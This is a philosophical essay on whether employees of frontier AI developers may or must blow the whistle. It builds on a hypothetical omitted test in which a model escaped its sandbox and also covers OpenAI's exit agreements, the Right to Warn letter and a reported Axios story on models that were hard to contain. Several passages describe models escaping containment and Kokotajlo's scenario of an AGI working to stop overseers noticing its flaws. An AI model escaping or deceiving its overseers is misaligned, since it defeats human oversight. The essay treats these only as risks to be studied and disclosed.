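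Davis's theory covers fewer people, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it applies only to current insiders, so Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden, who exposed American mass surveillance, would not count as whistleblowers. Many readers find that hard to accept. The philosopher George Brenkert takes a position between the two theories. He agrees with Davis that the firm's wrongdoing is what matters, but bases the employee's duty on preventing it, which someone who took no part in the wrong could also do.

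### Reporting as part of the job

De George and Davis both describe a lone individual facing an exceptional choice. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola think this is why the duty has been so hard to establish. They argue that if whistleblowing is one person's act of dissent, it can be praiseworthy but not a duty. They instead treat it as part of how an organisation holds its members to account.

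Their argument treats an organisation as a set of roles that depend on one another, each governed by rules. When one person misuses their role, the others can no longer do their own jobs properly, so the whole organisation is failing. Each member therefore owes it to the rest to point out the failure so that the organisation can correct itself. Jing (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, gives the example of an internal investigator, who is doing their job when they report corruption. Ceva and Bocchiola's later survey, *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), contrasts this "deontic" (duty-based) view with the "extrema ratio" view, which makes whistleblowing a last resort, and suggests using the two together.

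The engineer in our case belongs to an evaluation team, whose job is to find out what the model does and make sure the company's account of it is accurate. On this view, reporting the missing test is a routine part of that job and doesn't require a looming catastrophe or a crisis of conscience. The company, in turn, has a duty to give the engineer somewhere to report the problem and to respond to the report.

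It is less clear whether employees have a duty to report outside the company. The theory grew out of cases such as Snowden's and Chelsea Manning's, in which public officials misused power they held on the public's behalf. A private company's managers have no such mandate. But a frontier developer that publishes safety reports and files summaries with a state has invited outsiders to rely on its account, so they have some claim to an accurate one. An employee who corrects that account for a regulator is arguably making that system of disclosure work.

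Jing objects that the view is too idealistic, because it assumes organisations that are already open and work well, where wrongdoing is an occasional lapse. It has little to offer inside a body like the KGB or the CIA, which needs secrecy to function. Frontier developers fall somewhere between the two, since they have published procedures but also a great deal to hide. When those procedures fail, responsibility returns to the individual. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, a reply to related work by Ceva and a co-author, objects instead that disclosure should remain a last resort, because it is a poor routine way to hold people accountable. That seems right for disclosures to the press, which would make colleagues less frank if they became routine. It is less convincing for reports to a regulator, which can check an allegation quietly and drop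 it if it is wrong.

Jing also describes a more permissive view, from the legal scholars Richard Haigh and Peter Bowal, that freedom of conscience is enough to justify whistleblowing. But people's surroundings shape their consciences, so following conscience can lead them to report others wrongly, as when villagers reported their neighbours for witchcraft.

### The omitted test under De George and Davis

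The first condition on De George's list, serious harm, is difficult for the engineer to meet, because a model that gets out of a sandbox during a test has hurt nobody. The engineer has to show what the model could do if it got out while customers were using it. The harm might well be serious if it could take passwords and break into other systems, but not if it only left a few stray files on a test machine.

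The second condition requires the engineer to raise the concern with their manager and the report's editors, and the third requires them to take it to the head of safety and then the board. If the model is dangerous and all of these people dismiss the concern, the engineer may go public.

On these facts, the engineer is probably permitted to report outside the company but has no duty to, because a duty also requires meeting the fourth and fifth conditions. The fourth requires evidence that the test was sound and that the company was wrong to omit it. The test logs should convince an impartial observer that the model escaped, but they would not show either of these things. The fifth requires strong evidence that disclosure would prevent the harm. A regulator that can demand records might delay the release, but a news story might only embarrass the company for a week.

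The engineer meets some of Davis's conditions, having learned of the test through a job they took freely at a legitimate company. Whether the company is doing something seriously wrong depends on why the test is missing. Deliberately misleading the people who rely on a safety report would qualify. Dropping a broken test would not, although the company should have disclosed that in the report. The engineer's work fairly clearly contributes to any wrongdoing, because their team produced the passing results, which mislead readers only because the failure is left out. Davis also requires that the engineer's beliefs be justified and true. They don't yet know why the test was omitted, so they cannot yet claim a duty to report outside the company. Davis does not separately require them to exhaust internal channels, but asking inside the company is the obvious way to find out.

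Small changes to the facts make the two theories imply different conclusions. The table assumes that the engineer has good evidence and has raised the matter internally without success.

| What happened | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Managers hid a dangerous result, and disclosure would very likely stop the release | Must report | Must report |
| Managers hid a dangerous result, but the release will go ahead regardless | May report | Must report |
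| Managers hid the result, but the model could do little harm outside the sandbox | Conditions not met | Must report, if the deception is serious |
| Colleagues honestly but mistakenly judged the test faulty, and the model is dangerous | May report, and must if disclosure would very likely stop the release | No duty, unless releasing the model is itself a serious wrong |
| An office accountant comes across a dangerous result that managers hid | Same as for the engineer | Probably no duty |

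Davis's view is more convincing in the second and third rows. A safety report that managers have knowingly falsified is serious even if this model turns out to be harmless, because the public will read the next report too. De George's view is more convincing in the last two. The people a dangerous model might injure are no safer because the managers acted in good faith or because an accountant found the file.

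In practice, nobody has to choose between De George's theory and Davis's. Each man set out conditions that are enough to justify disclosure without ruling out others, so an engineer can acquire a duty to disclose either because of the danger or because they took part in a deception. The theories do compete as explanations of why whistleblowing is right. Davis's better explains cases involving falsified reports, and De George's those involving dangerous products.

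### When the harm is only probable

De George's first condition is about harm that the product *will* do. That wording fits the Pinto. Any one car was very unlikely to burn, but Ford sold more than a million of them, so some were almost certain to. The wording fits the worst dangers at AI companies less well. A model might have a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills 100,000 people. It will most likely kill nobody, and then no one will ever find out whether the warning was sound.

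The best reply is to count exposure to a grave risk as a harm, and to weight the possible harm by its probability. In the example the average loss is ten deaths, which few people would call trivial in a consumer product. But anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can multiply it by a tiny probability and still get an alarming figure, so the condition would no longer exclude anything. The probability therefore needs its own evidence, such as several escapes from a sandbox, rather than a general argument about the dangers of superhuman AI.

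The developers have also made the problem easier by publishing thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which they promise stronger precautions. An employee who can show that the company has passed a threshold without taking the promised precautions does not need to prove how likely the disaster is, because the company has already stated what it regards as too dangerous. This helps only where the threshold is clear, and METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning line suggest that some thresholds are unclear.

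Concealed risk poses no special difficulty for Davis's complicity theory, since deceiving people about a danger is wrong whether or not the danger materialises. An Oxford University Press publication mentions a similar justification, that whistleblowing is right whenever it increases people's autonomy. Customers deciding whether to connect a model to their own systems could decide better if they knew about the escapes. A company that openly says its product might be catastrophic and builds it anyway is a harder case for Davis. Some employees would call that a serious wrong and others a defensible gamble, and the complicity theory gives no way to decide between them.

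### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

An AI engineer's evidence is usually a text log, which is harder for an impartial observer to assess than a burnt fuel tank because anyone could have forged it. Even a genuine log may mislead, because models behave differently from one run to the next and a worried engineer will naturally keep the runs that seemed worrying. An outsider could settle the matter by repeating the test, but only with access to the unreleased model. Publishing enough detail for others to judge might also reveal trade secrets.

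*A justification of whistleblowing* requires a disclosure to be informative, truthful and supported by evidence. To be informative, the engineer would give the name and date of the test and say how often it was run. To be truthful, the engineer would report the number of runs in which the model stayed put and admit that the reason for the omission is unknown. A careful reader can learn a fair amount from such an account without being able to confirm it.

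De George's fourth condition is easier to meet if the impartial observer can be a regulator, or an outside evaluator with enough access, who could check the engineer's statement against the company's records. Boisjoly's evidence carried such weight partly because he gave it, with internal memos, to a commission that could question his managers about the same events. An engineer who reports to such a body needs to know exactly where the proof is, but does not need to remove it from the company.

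Where no such body exists, on De George's view the engineer usually has no duty to report outside, though they may still be permitted to. But the weaker the evidence, the more Bok's point about accusation matters, and the stronger the case for describing what the test found without making any claim about who hid it.

### The researcher who did not cause the danger

Many of the people who know most about a model's dangers work on reducing them. This is a difficulty for Davis, who bases the duty to speak on complicity. A safety researcher can say, with some justice, that they are not complicit, because the model would be more dangerous without their work. It would be strange if that freed them from the duty while a programmer who made the model more capable, and knows less about the risk, remained bound by it.

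In the engineer's case, safety work can contribute to a deception without contributing to the danger, because the company is using the evaluation team's results to persuade people that the model is safe. A more careful and respected team makes the report more persuasive, and so plays a greater part in misleading its readers.

That answer doesn't cover a researcher whose work appears nowhere in the report. Some philosophers hold that silence can itself make a person complicit if they had an obligation to object, but this doesn't explain where the obligation comes from. Ceva and Bocchiola's theory helps more because it bases the obligation on the person's role. A company hires safety researchers to notice dangers and report them, so they have the clearest duty to do so, whoever caused the danger. How much the duty demands can still vary. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing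 on political corruption* argues that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to resist a wrong and share responsibility for it unequally. A head of safety who signed the report bears more responsibility than a contractor who ran two of the tests.

If the duty comes from contributing to the wrong, the engineer could apparently escape it by resigning, even though the readers of the safety report would be no better informed. Davis's theory looks weakest here because it applies only to current insiders. The natural repair is to extend it to former employees whose work the company still uses to support a false statement, since they still have a part in that statement.

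### When there is no time to go through the channels

Under De George's third condition, the engineer must take the concern as far as the board, which may be impossible if the release is on Friday. OpenAI's procedure sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, so a manager who wanted the release to go ahead would only need to delay handling the concern.

An employee can meet the last-resort condition without trying every internal procedure. In setting out the standard theory, Davis said the employee should use as many as are reasonable given the danger to others and to the employee's own safety. Bok likewise allowed people to bypass the usual routes when there is no time to use them, or when the people in charge of them are part of the problem. So the engineer might write to the head of safety and a board member on the same morning, tell them plainly that the report is wrong and the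 release is close, and go to a regulator if nobody has answered by Thursday.

The worry about this exception is that it could always seem to apply, because AI companies release new models every few months and an employee convinced that the stakes are enormous will find every week urgent. A narrower test is whether waiting for the next internal step would allow something irreversible to happen. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them, since people will have copied them within hours. The engineer has much more reason to wait if the company plans to offer the model through its own servers, because it can withdraw the model the following week, though a week of access can be long enough for some kinds of damage. A model already running inside the company could be dangerous without any release, so the release date matters very little in that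 case.

Who receives a disclosure matters as much as when it is made. OpenAI permits its employees to go straight to a regulator, so it is hard to see what loyalty they breach by doing so, even though they skip De George's third condition, that internal channels be exhausted first. That condition is still mostly justified for disclosures to the press and the public, where a mistaken accusation does the most damage and is hardest to take back.

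## The view that employees may warn outsiders about dangers that break no law

Suppose the engineer's company always meant to keep the model for its own research, so it publishes no safety report. The managers know about the sandbox escapes, think the risk acceptable and go ahead. They have met every legal duty to report and deceived nobody, so a regulator may have no grounds to act, and Davis's theory gives the engineer no clear duty to speak.

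On a broader view, the engineer may still warn people outside the company, even if the conduct is legal and the listener has no power to stop it. The listener could be a journalist, an independent expert or the general public. De George's conditions don't mention the law either, but they allow publicity only as a last resort against a product that will do serious harm. Supporters of the broader view think people's ignorance of a grave risk they are running can be reason enough to warn them. But Boot writes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that reports to the public raise more ethical questions than reports to managers or supervisory authorities.

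Such warnings often concern a company's priorities. Many developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work. Fortune (2024) reported that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. No law sets how many safety researchers a company must employ, and 16 may have been enough. But outsiders deciding how far to trust OpenAI's safety promises would want to know the number, and they could hardly have learned it on their own.

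### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed this in two articles, which the technology blog Pixel Envy quotes in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee declined to sign and took legal advice, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him that it could prevent him from selling it.

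That was a serious threat, because OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded and people could sell them only in rounds the company organised. In at least two rounds, the company let current employees sell up to $10 million and former employees up to $2 million, according to CNBC reporting quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8* (2024).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would build AGI responsibly. He understood from the paperwork that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days unless he signed an agreement not to criticise the company. He estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, but he and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise OpenAI mattered more, and he refused to sign. He was still bound by the promise of confidentiality he had made on joining, so he could criticise the company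 but not reveal its secrets. OpenAI later restored his equity, according to Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented him.

About a week after Vox's first article, OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). It also said it would drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and release people who had already signed, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) included an apology from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to people's equity, but Gizmodo reported that leaked documents containing this threat carried his signature and those of other executives.

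The release was less clear than the announcement. In its emails, OpenAI told some recipients that it was releasing them, and others only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. One former employee, Jeremy Schlatter, noticed that he was still bound not to mention the agreement, and had to ask permission before he could say that it no longer applied to him.

The episode supports the broader view. Somebody gave Vox confidential documents about a practice that nobody had shown to be illegal, and the company abandoned the practice within days. But it was an easy case, because an exit agreement contains no technical secrets and publishing one endangers nobody.

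Ending the ban on criticism left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place. Beth Barnes of METR, who had signed an exit agreement when she left OpenAI, thought these agreements did more to silence people than the ban did, since they cover any criticism based on what someone saw at work. She also said that critics can face informal pressure, because a company can become less keen to collaborate with them or make life harder for their friends who still work there.

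### The Right to Warn letter

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

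They asked AI companies to commit to four principles. William Saunders, one of the group, explained what kind of information each principle covers in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. The table's last column compares the principles with OpenAI's conduct and its January 2026 policy.

| What companies should promise | Information covered, according to Saunders | OpenAI by 2026 |
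|---|---|---|
| No agreements against criticism over risk, and no threats to vested equity | Public facts and personal opinions | Largely met |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Confidential information, which the recipients keep confidential | Partly met |
| A culture of open criticism, including in public | Confidential information, except trade secrets | Partly met |
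| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risk after other processes have failed | Any confidential information relevant to the concern | Not met |

The demand for an anonymous channel counts as partly met because OpenAI's staff can report anonymously to the company and may go to a regulator without telling it. But Saunders wanted reports to go simultaneously to every board member, a regulator and technically qualified people outside the company, so that nobody with an interest in burying a concern could be the only one to hear it. OpenAI's anonymous line also predates the letter, so the signatories cannot take credit for it.

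Open criticism has become more common. Employees publicly backed Coxon's warning, for example. But OpenAI still treats leaks to the media as misconduct, which rules out the fourth principle and limits the third. The other companies are harder to judge because several had published no whistleblowing policy by January 2026.

The signatories say that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, employees should try it before going to the public. Until then, they should be free to go to the public, but they should never release confidential information unnecessarily. Saunders gives the example of an employee who reports a concern anonymously, gets no reply within the 30 days the company promised, and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as she can. She would be in the wrong if she instead ignored the process and posted an angry thread containing the company's intellectual property.

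Saunders treats trade secrets separately and limits them to information that would help another organisation copy a system. Companies often call everything else confidential too, including discussions that would embarrass them but would not help a competitor. His example is a company whose staff say openly at work that they do not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee could repeat that outside the company without revealing anything about the technology.

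The third and fourth principles are not fully consistent. On Saunders's reading, the third allows employees to tell the public about confidential matters immediately if no trade secrets are involved. But the fourth, as the signatories worded it, requires people to try an adequate reporting process before they publish any confidential information about risk. A company that adopted the letter would have to decide whether the engineer could describe the sandbox escapes to a journalist immediately or only after an internal report had failed.

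### Why the public might have a claim to know

The case for the broader view depends on who bears the risk. If a model escapes control or helps someone build a weapon, most of the victims will be people who never dealt with the company. Unlike its employees and investors, they did not accept the risk in return for anything. They can at least claim a right to know about it, because otherwise they cannot take precautions, object, or vote for someone who would stop it.

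The company has the relevant facts and a financial reason to play them down. This would be a problem even if its executives were honest, because people who profit from a danger are badly placed to decide alone how much others should hear about it. Jacob Hilton, another signatory, pointed out that an employee who sees a company break one of its public safety promises may have nobody to tell except the company.

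Tenants have a claim to know that the wiring in their building is dangerous, but the landlord owes them that information, and this argument doesn't yet show that the landlord's bookkeeper may break a promise to tell them. The signatories' answer is that employees are among the few people able to hold these companies to account "so long as there is no effective government oversight". On this reasoning, the permission lasts only while such oversight is missing. If the engineer could take the sandbox results to officials with the skill to judge them and the power to act, there would be much less reason to call a newspaper. Lessig made the related point that employees already have a right to report illegal activity, so if the law required a safety precaution, they could also report its absence.

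The public has a claim to know only some of what a company does. Developers say openly that their technology could be catastrophic, so people can learn that without a leak. People lack the facts that would change their estimate of the danger, such as the failure of a particular safeguard.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo predicted that the first company to train AGI would hide it for months while using it to speed up its own research, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and government intervention. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and an even smaller group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. That group would consult few outside experts because each one might leak.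 If they misjudged the system, it might work to stop them from noticing the mistake. Even if they were right, a handful of people would control a technology that could give them power over everybody else.

Kokotajlo once believed that openness would make rivals race harder and cut corners on safety. He changed his mind because he concluded that they were already racing about as hard as they could. His historical example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, which kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison works less well for American companies competing with one another, because they probably spy less effectively than the Soviet Union did and could learn something new from an announcement. He admits that openness has costs and says he is not confident in his conclusions.

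He proposed that companies publish the best test scores of their internal models and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to them. The companies would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believe they are not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without prior approval. They would not release the models' weights, because terrorists could use them.

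These proposals are for companies and governments, and they do not show that an employee may impose openness on an unwilling employer, but they do bear on who should hear a warning. Kokotajlo expects a company in this position to tell the president about its secret project early and present it as a matter of national security. A president who already knew would be inclined to see a whistleblower as a traitor. If that is right, reporting to the executive branch could fail when the danger was greatest, and the engineer would have a stronger reason to turn to Congress or the public. But this is only a prediction, and an engineer would need some evidence that officials were protecting the company before relying on it.

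### Delmas on state secrets

The philosopher Candice Delmas has defended unauthorised disclosure in government, where the case against it is stronger. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas 2015) discusses people who take classified information and make it public, as Edward Snowden did. On her account, citizens in a democracy have collectively settled who decides what the state may keep secret, and leakers override that arrangement on their own authority in order to challenge how officials use their power. She thinks this explains what is wrong with leaking, rather than a broken promise or disloyalty, and she calls it "political vigilantism".

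She thinks leakers can still be justified under three conditions. The government must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate. Leakers should normally try lawful routes first, unless they have reason to think these would be useless. They must also limit the harm by editing the material and choosing its recipients carefully.

Delmas's examples show why the secret need not be a crime. Chelsea Manning's leaks included counts of the dead in Iraq and Afghanistan. Keeping a count was not wrong, but the White House had denied having one. Federal judges disagreed about whether the surveillance Snowden revealed was legal, but Delmas thinks this does not weaken his case, because the public should have known about it either way. She also excuses Snowden for not complaining internally first. Years earlier, Thomas Drake had objected through official channels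 to surveillance by the same agency, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act after he later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper. She is more critical of how the diplomatic cables Manning leaked were published, because nobody edited them carefully enough to protect the people they named.

The engineer's disclosure is easier to justify than Snowden's in one way, because voters never chose the company's managers or gave them authority to decide what the public may know. It is harder to justify in another way, because governments owe citizens an account of what they do in the citizens' name, while a private firm does not normally have to explain its lawful business to outsiders. The public's claim to know what an AI company is doing therefore has to rest on the risk involved. That claim is convincing when the danger could reach everybody, because people usually expect their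 elected representatives to decide whether to run such a risk. It is much less convincing when the danger is an ordinary product fault.

The company can also make a democratic argument. Legislators wrote the laws that protect trade secrets and decided how much developers must disclose. An engineer who publishes more than that on the grounds that the legislators decided badly is doing something close to what Delmas calls vigilantism. The engineer can answer that the legislators didn't know about results like these, and that telling them allows them to decide again. This is a good reason to reveal that the model escaped but not to reveal the training method, because no legislature can make the method secret again once it is public.

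### Objections from people in the field

The letter did not identify a single dangerous model, failed test or broken promise. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said when he signed it that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer, and that he wanted protection in place in case somebody did. That is a sensible reason to ask for a procedure, but the letter is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous any company was in 2024. Other signatories may have known more and been unable to say so because confidentiality agreements covered the details. Readers cannot tell whether a signatory who reported no danger knew of none or was not free to discuss it.

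Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that confidential information from a leading developer can be "outright dangerous" if made public, and that the letter would let safety staff release it whenever they thought fit. He would have preferred to protect only discussions of risk that revealed no confidential information. He also expected product teams to stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers might publicise what they heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues asked her opinion on launches even though they knew she might delay them. Those colleagues were willing to consult an internal critic, but they might have been less frank with someone who might go to the press.

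Achiam overstated what the signatories wanted, since they accepted that people should use an adequate internal process first. But employees themselves would judge whether a process was adequate, and where none existed they could go straight to the public. Mowshowitz supported the other three principles but thought this one would do more harm than good. He preferred to keep the rule against leaking and rely on people to break it, and accept the consequences, when the danger was serious enough. That would deter frivolous leaks, but it would also deter anyone who could not afford to lose a lawsuit, however good their evidence. Mowshowitz agreed that companies should at least not sue or blacklist people for sounding the alarm.

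A rule that protects only trade secrets could still let employees publish dangerous details. Prompts that get a model to explain how to make a pathogen have little value to a competitor and may not be a trade secret, but the engineer should not publish them. Delmas's duty to limit harm rules out publishing them, while the signatories' promise not to release confidential information "unnecessarily" does so only if everyone agrees on what is necessary.

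The letter also sets no threshold for how serious a risk must be. The signatories' examples ranged from worsening inequality to human extinction, and Saunders counts any argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it. That would include a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. Companies' published safety thresholds help fill this gap, but they leave out dangers a company didn't think of.

It makes more sense to require a more serious risk, and stronger evidence of it, as an employee reveals more. An employee who criticises a company using public facts should not have to show any particular level of danger. Revealing a confidential test result should require a serious risk to people outside the company. Publishing technical detail that would help someone copy or misuse a system is almost never justified, because people can understand a warning without it.

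### The Axios report of November 2026

The Axios article on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI is a recent example of such a warning. Its sources' complaints do not depend on anyone having broken the law. They told Mills that researchers had no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared the companies would put profits before safety. The article contains nothing that would help someone build or misuse a model.

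Readers can check parts of it. The companies clearly have stronger models than the ones they sell, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Anthropic's head of alignment had also expressed some of the worry publicly, writing on X in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". In the replies that Mills printed, the companies did not dispute the main claims. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

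Readers cannot check the most alarming claim, that the strongest models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, because the article does not name the models or the tests, or give a failure rate. The claim could describe anything from a model that got out of one badly built sandbox to a model that defeats every safeguard the company has. Readers also cannot tell whether the "many" employees who share the fear are most of the staff or a small minority. More than two dozen sources are much better than two, but several may have heard about the same test, and worried employees are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. Some sources thought the problem fixable and others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and this disagreement makes it less likely that they were repeating an agreed line.

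More detail would have made the claims easier to check, but it could have exposed the sources. If an article gives the date and failure rate of a particular test, the company can look up who saw the results. The independent body that Saunders proposed would reduce this problem, because it could examine the confidential evidence and publish only its verdict. Outside evaluators can already do something similar when a company lets them. If nobody independent has seen the evidence, an article like this one is most useful to officials, who can learn from it what to request. A legislator could request the containment test results for each company's strongest unreleased model and compare them with what the sources told Mills.

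## The view that covert work against an employer can be justified

Mills's sources at Anthropic and OpenAI presumably went back to work without telling their managers whom they had spoken to. An employee who leaks like this repeatedly becomes a covert informant. On the most permissive of the four views, such secrecy can be right when the danger is grave enough. Some who hold this view would also allow taking a job at a developer to inform on it, or to damage its work from within.

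Spying and obstruction need separate defences because an informant gives outsiders facts and lets them decide what to do, while someone who obstructs the work decides alone. The people affected by obstruction may never learn that there was a decision to make. Both can bring civil or criminal liability, but that doesn't settle whether they are ever morally right.

### Fabre's defence of spying

The Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre defended espionage at length in *Spying through a Glass Darkly* (2022). She defines it as seeking information that others would rather keep secret and that someone needs to conduct foreign policy. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the book leaves out covert operations and spying by the police at home. An informant at an AI company therefore falls outside its subject. But Fabre argues from general principles about when one person may harm another,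 not from a separate morality for spies, and those principles apply to engineers too.

Fabre's main claim, which she restated in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law* (2024), is that spying is right only as a means of preventing violations of fundamental rights. By these she means rights to the freedoms and resources people need for a flourishing life. The spying must also be necessary, likely to work and proportionate to the harm it does. She thinks spying that meets all these conditions is a duty.

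People normally have a right to keep their secrets, but Fabre gives two reasons why this right may not protect them, according to Parry's review of her book *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* in the journal Mind. People can lose the right, either because they bear enough responsibility for a threat to others or because they already owe help to those in danger. Or they can keep it, but a much greater good outweighs it. Parry points out that Fabre often works out what we may do to people by asking what they would have to do themselves. Managers who hid a dangerous test result ought to have disclosed it, so they can hardly complain when an informant does. This reasoning doesn't give the informant a right to reveal how the managers trained the model, because they had no duty to disclose that.

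Spies usually have to act before they know all the facts. Fabre says that their evidence can justify them in acting, even if it later turns out to be misleading. They need evidence of a wrong, and evidence that spying is a necessary, proportionate and probably effective response. In her book's discussion of bulk data collection, she argued that the first grounds for suspicion must come from open sources, but she has since accepted that they could come from an ally or an informant.

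In either version, the spy needs some grounds before starting. This condition is hard to meet for an insider planted at an AI company, who has not yet seen anything there. A general fear of advanced AI is not evidence that a particular company is hiding a particular result.

### Deception, treason and recruitment

Fabre's simplest case of deception is an agent who befriends guerrilla fighters to learn when they will attack. The fighters have forfeited their right not to be deceived. In a second version, the agent moves into a commander's household and also has to deceive the commander's family, who have done nothing wrong. Fabre originally thought the agent was permitted to deceive the relatives only as a side effect of deceiving the commander. The philosopher Lars Christie objected that because the relatives might expose the agent, the agent is permitted to deceive them on purpose to stop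 them from becoming a threat. Fabre now accepts this, though she still thinks deceiving people on purpose is harder to justify than deceiving them as a side effect.

A covert informant's teammates are in much the same position as the agent's family. Most have hidden nothing, and some would tell the company's security staff if they found out. But the family counts as a threat only because the agent's mission is already just and exposing it would get people killed. A colleague who reports an informant may be protecting a legitimate secret. The informant therefore needs a good case for the mission before treating colleagues as obstacles to it.

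Fabre argues in *The morality of treason* (2020) that passing secret intelligence to foreigners without authorisation is sometimes permissible and sometimes even required. She thinks a duty of loyalty lapses when the group violates other people's basic rights, just as nobody can validly pledge loyalty to a Mafia boss who does the same. According to Parry's review, she holds that betrayal makes an unjustified disclosure worse, but that a member who discloses for good reasons needs no stronger justification than an outsider would. The duty to disclose weakens as the personal sacrifice grows. It becomes more demanding if the person shares responsibility for the wrong, which brings Fabre close to Davis's complicity theory.

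Parry suggests that membership may even make betrayal easier to justify. People have an interest in not becoming wrongdoers, and we owe it to those close to us to protect that interest. A friend on the evaluation team might later be glad that someone stopped a false report from going out under their name. But this is a better argument for confronting the friend than for informing in secret, since that gives them the chance to correct the report themselves.

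Outside groups may also want to recruit informants instead of waiting for them to come forward. Fabre allows intelligence agencies to use incentives and pressure, including some threats of blackmail, but rules out sexual entrapment. She defends such threats on the ground that they can make officials do what they already had a duty to do. This argument would not cover a campaign group that pressured a frightened junior researcher who had no part in any wrongdoing.

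The number of informants matters too. In *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Informer*, Dudai (2023) argues that large-scale recruitment of informers, in conflicts such as the one in Northern Ireland, can do serious harm even though each recruitment may be defensible, because it spreads mistrust and makes people less willing to volunteer information. Fabre conceded that mass recruitment with these effects cannot be justified. If several campaign groups kept informants at every developer, managers would probably suspect the safety researchers first and tell them less.

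### Spying on companies

Fabre extends her theory to economic espionage, which she defines in *Reply to Critics* (2023) as acquiring secrets from private economic actors. In her main example, a country that is losing a war against an unjust aggressor may spy on the firms that supply the aggressor with weapons and computing, because their work helps to threaten people's basic rights. Parry gives a peacetime example from Fabre's book, in which a developing country spies on a drug company that is overcharging for life-saving medicines, so that the country can negotiate a fair price.

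She does not allow spying for commercial advantage. This rules out selling a training method to a rival developer. It also counts against giving the method for free to a rival that seems more careful, since the rival gains the same advantage and the employee may be wrong about how careful it is.

Bellaby (2023), in *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, thinks Fabre is still too permissive. When a firm loses its secrets, the damage spreads to its workers, customers and investors, and to the people who depend on them, most of whom have done nothing to deserve it. He finds spying to gain an advantage more troubling than spying to keep leaders informed, because gaining an advantage requires someone else to lose. Fabre replied that economic espionage need not work this way, but agreed that she would have to reject it if the harm to innocent people proved disproportionate.

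Bellaby's distinction is useful at an AI company. If the engineer tells a regulator about the sandbox escapes, a delayed release may harm the company's staff and investors. Handing over the model itself does them more harm and may also spread the danger, because more people can then misuse it.

### What carries over from states to private persons

Fabre says her theory is not centred on states. The opponents in her examples can be guerrilla groups or national liberation movements, and she accepts that non-governmental organisations may sometimes gather secret intelligence. On her account, a spy does not strictly need anyone's authorisation. In November 1939 Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a German scientist at Siemens, gave the British embassy in Oslo detailed information about Germany's military use of electronics. He acted entirely on his own initiative, and Fabre finds it plausible that he was right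 to do so.

Mayer used what he had learned at work to warn outsiders about his employer's customer, which makes him an encouraging example for a covert informant. But he had no honest German regulator or free press to turn to. States at war, too, can seldom turn to anyone with the power to hold the other side to account. An AI developer in California is subject to courts, a legislature and officials who can question it. These institutions know too little about the models, but its engineers can tell them more without becoming spies. So Fabre's condition of necessity, which Mayer met easily, is the hardest one for an engineer to meet.

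Fabre also attaches conditions to acting without authorisation. In earlier work on war, she argued that rebels who cannot consult the people they fight for must have good reason to think those people would consent, and must set up ways for those people to hold them to account afterwards. She also thinks that a society able to regulate its spies by law has a moral duty to do so. A private group that placed informants in AI companies could say that the public would want to know about dangerous models, and it would probably be right about some of them, but it would find it harder to explain how the public could hold it to account.

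### Reporters and union organisers

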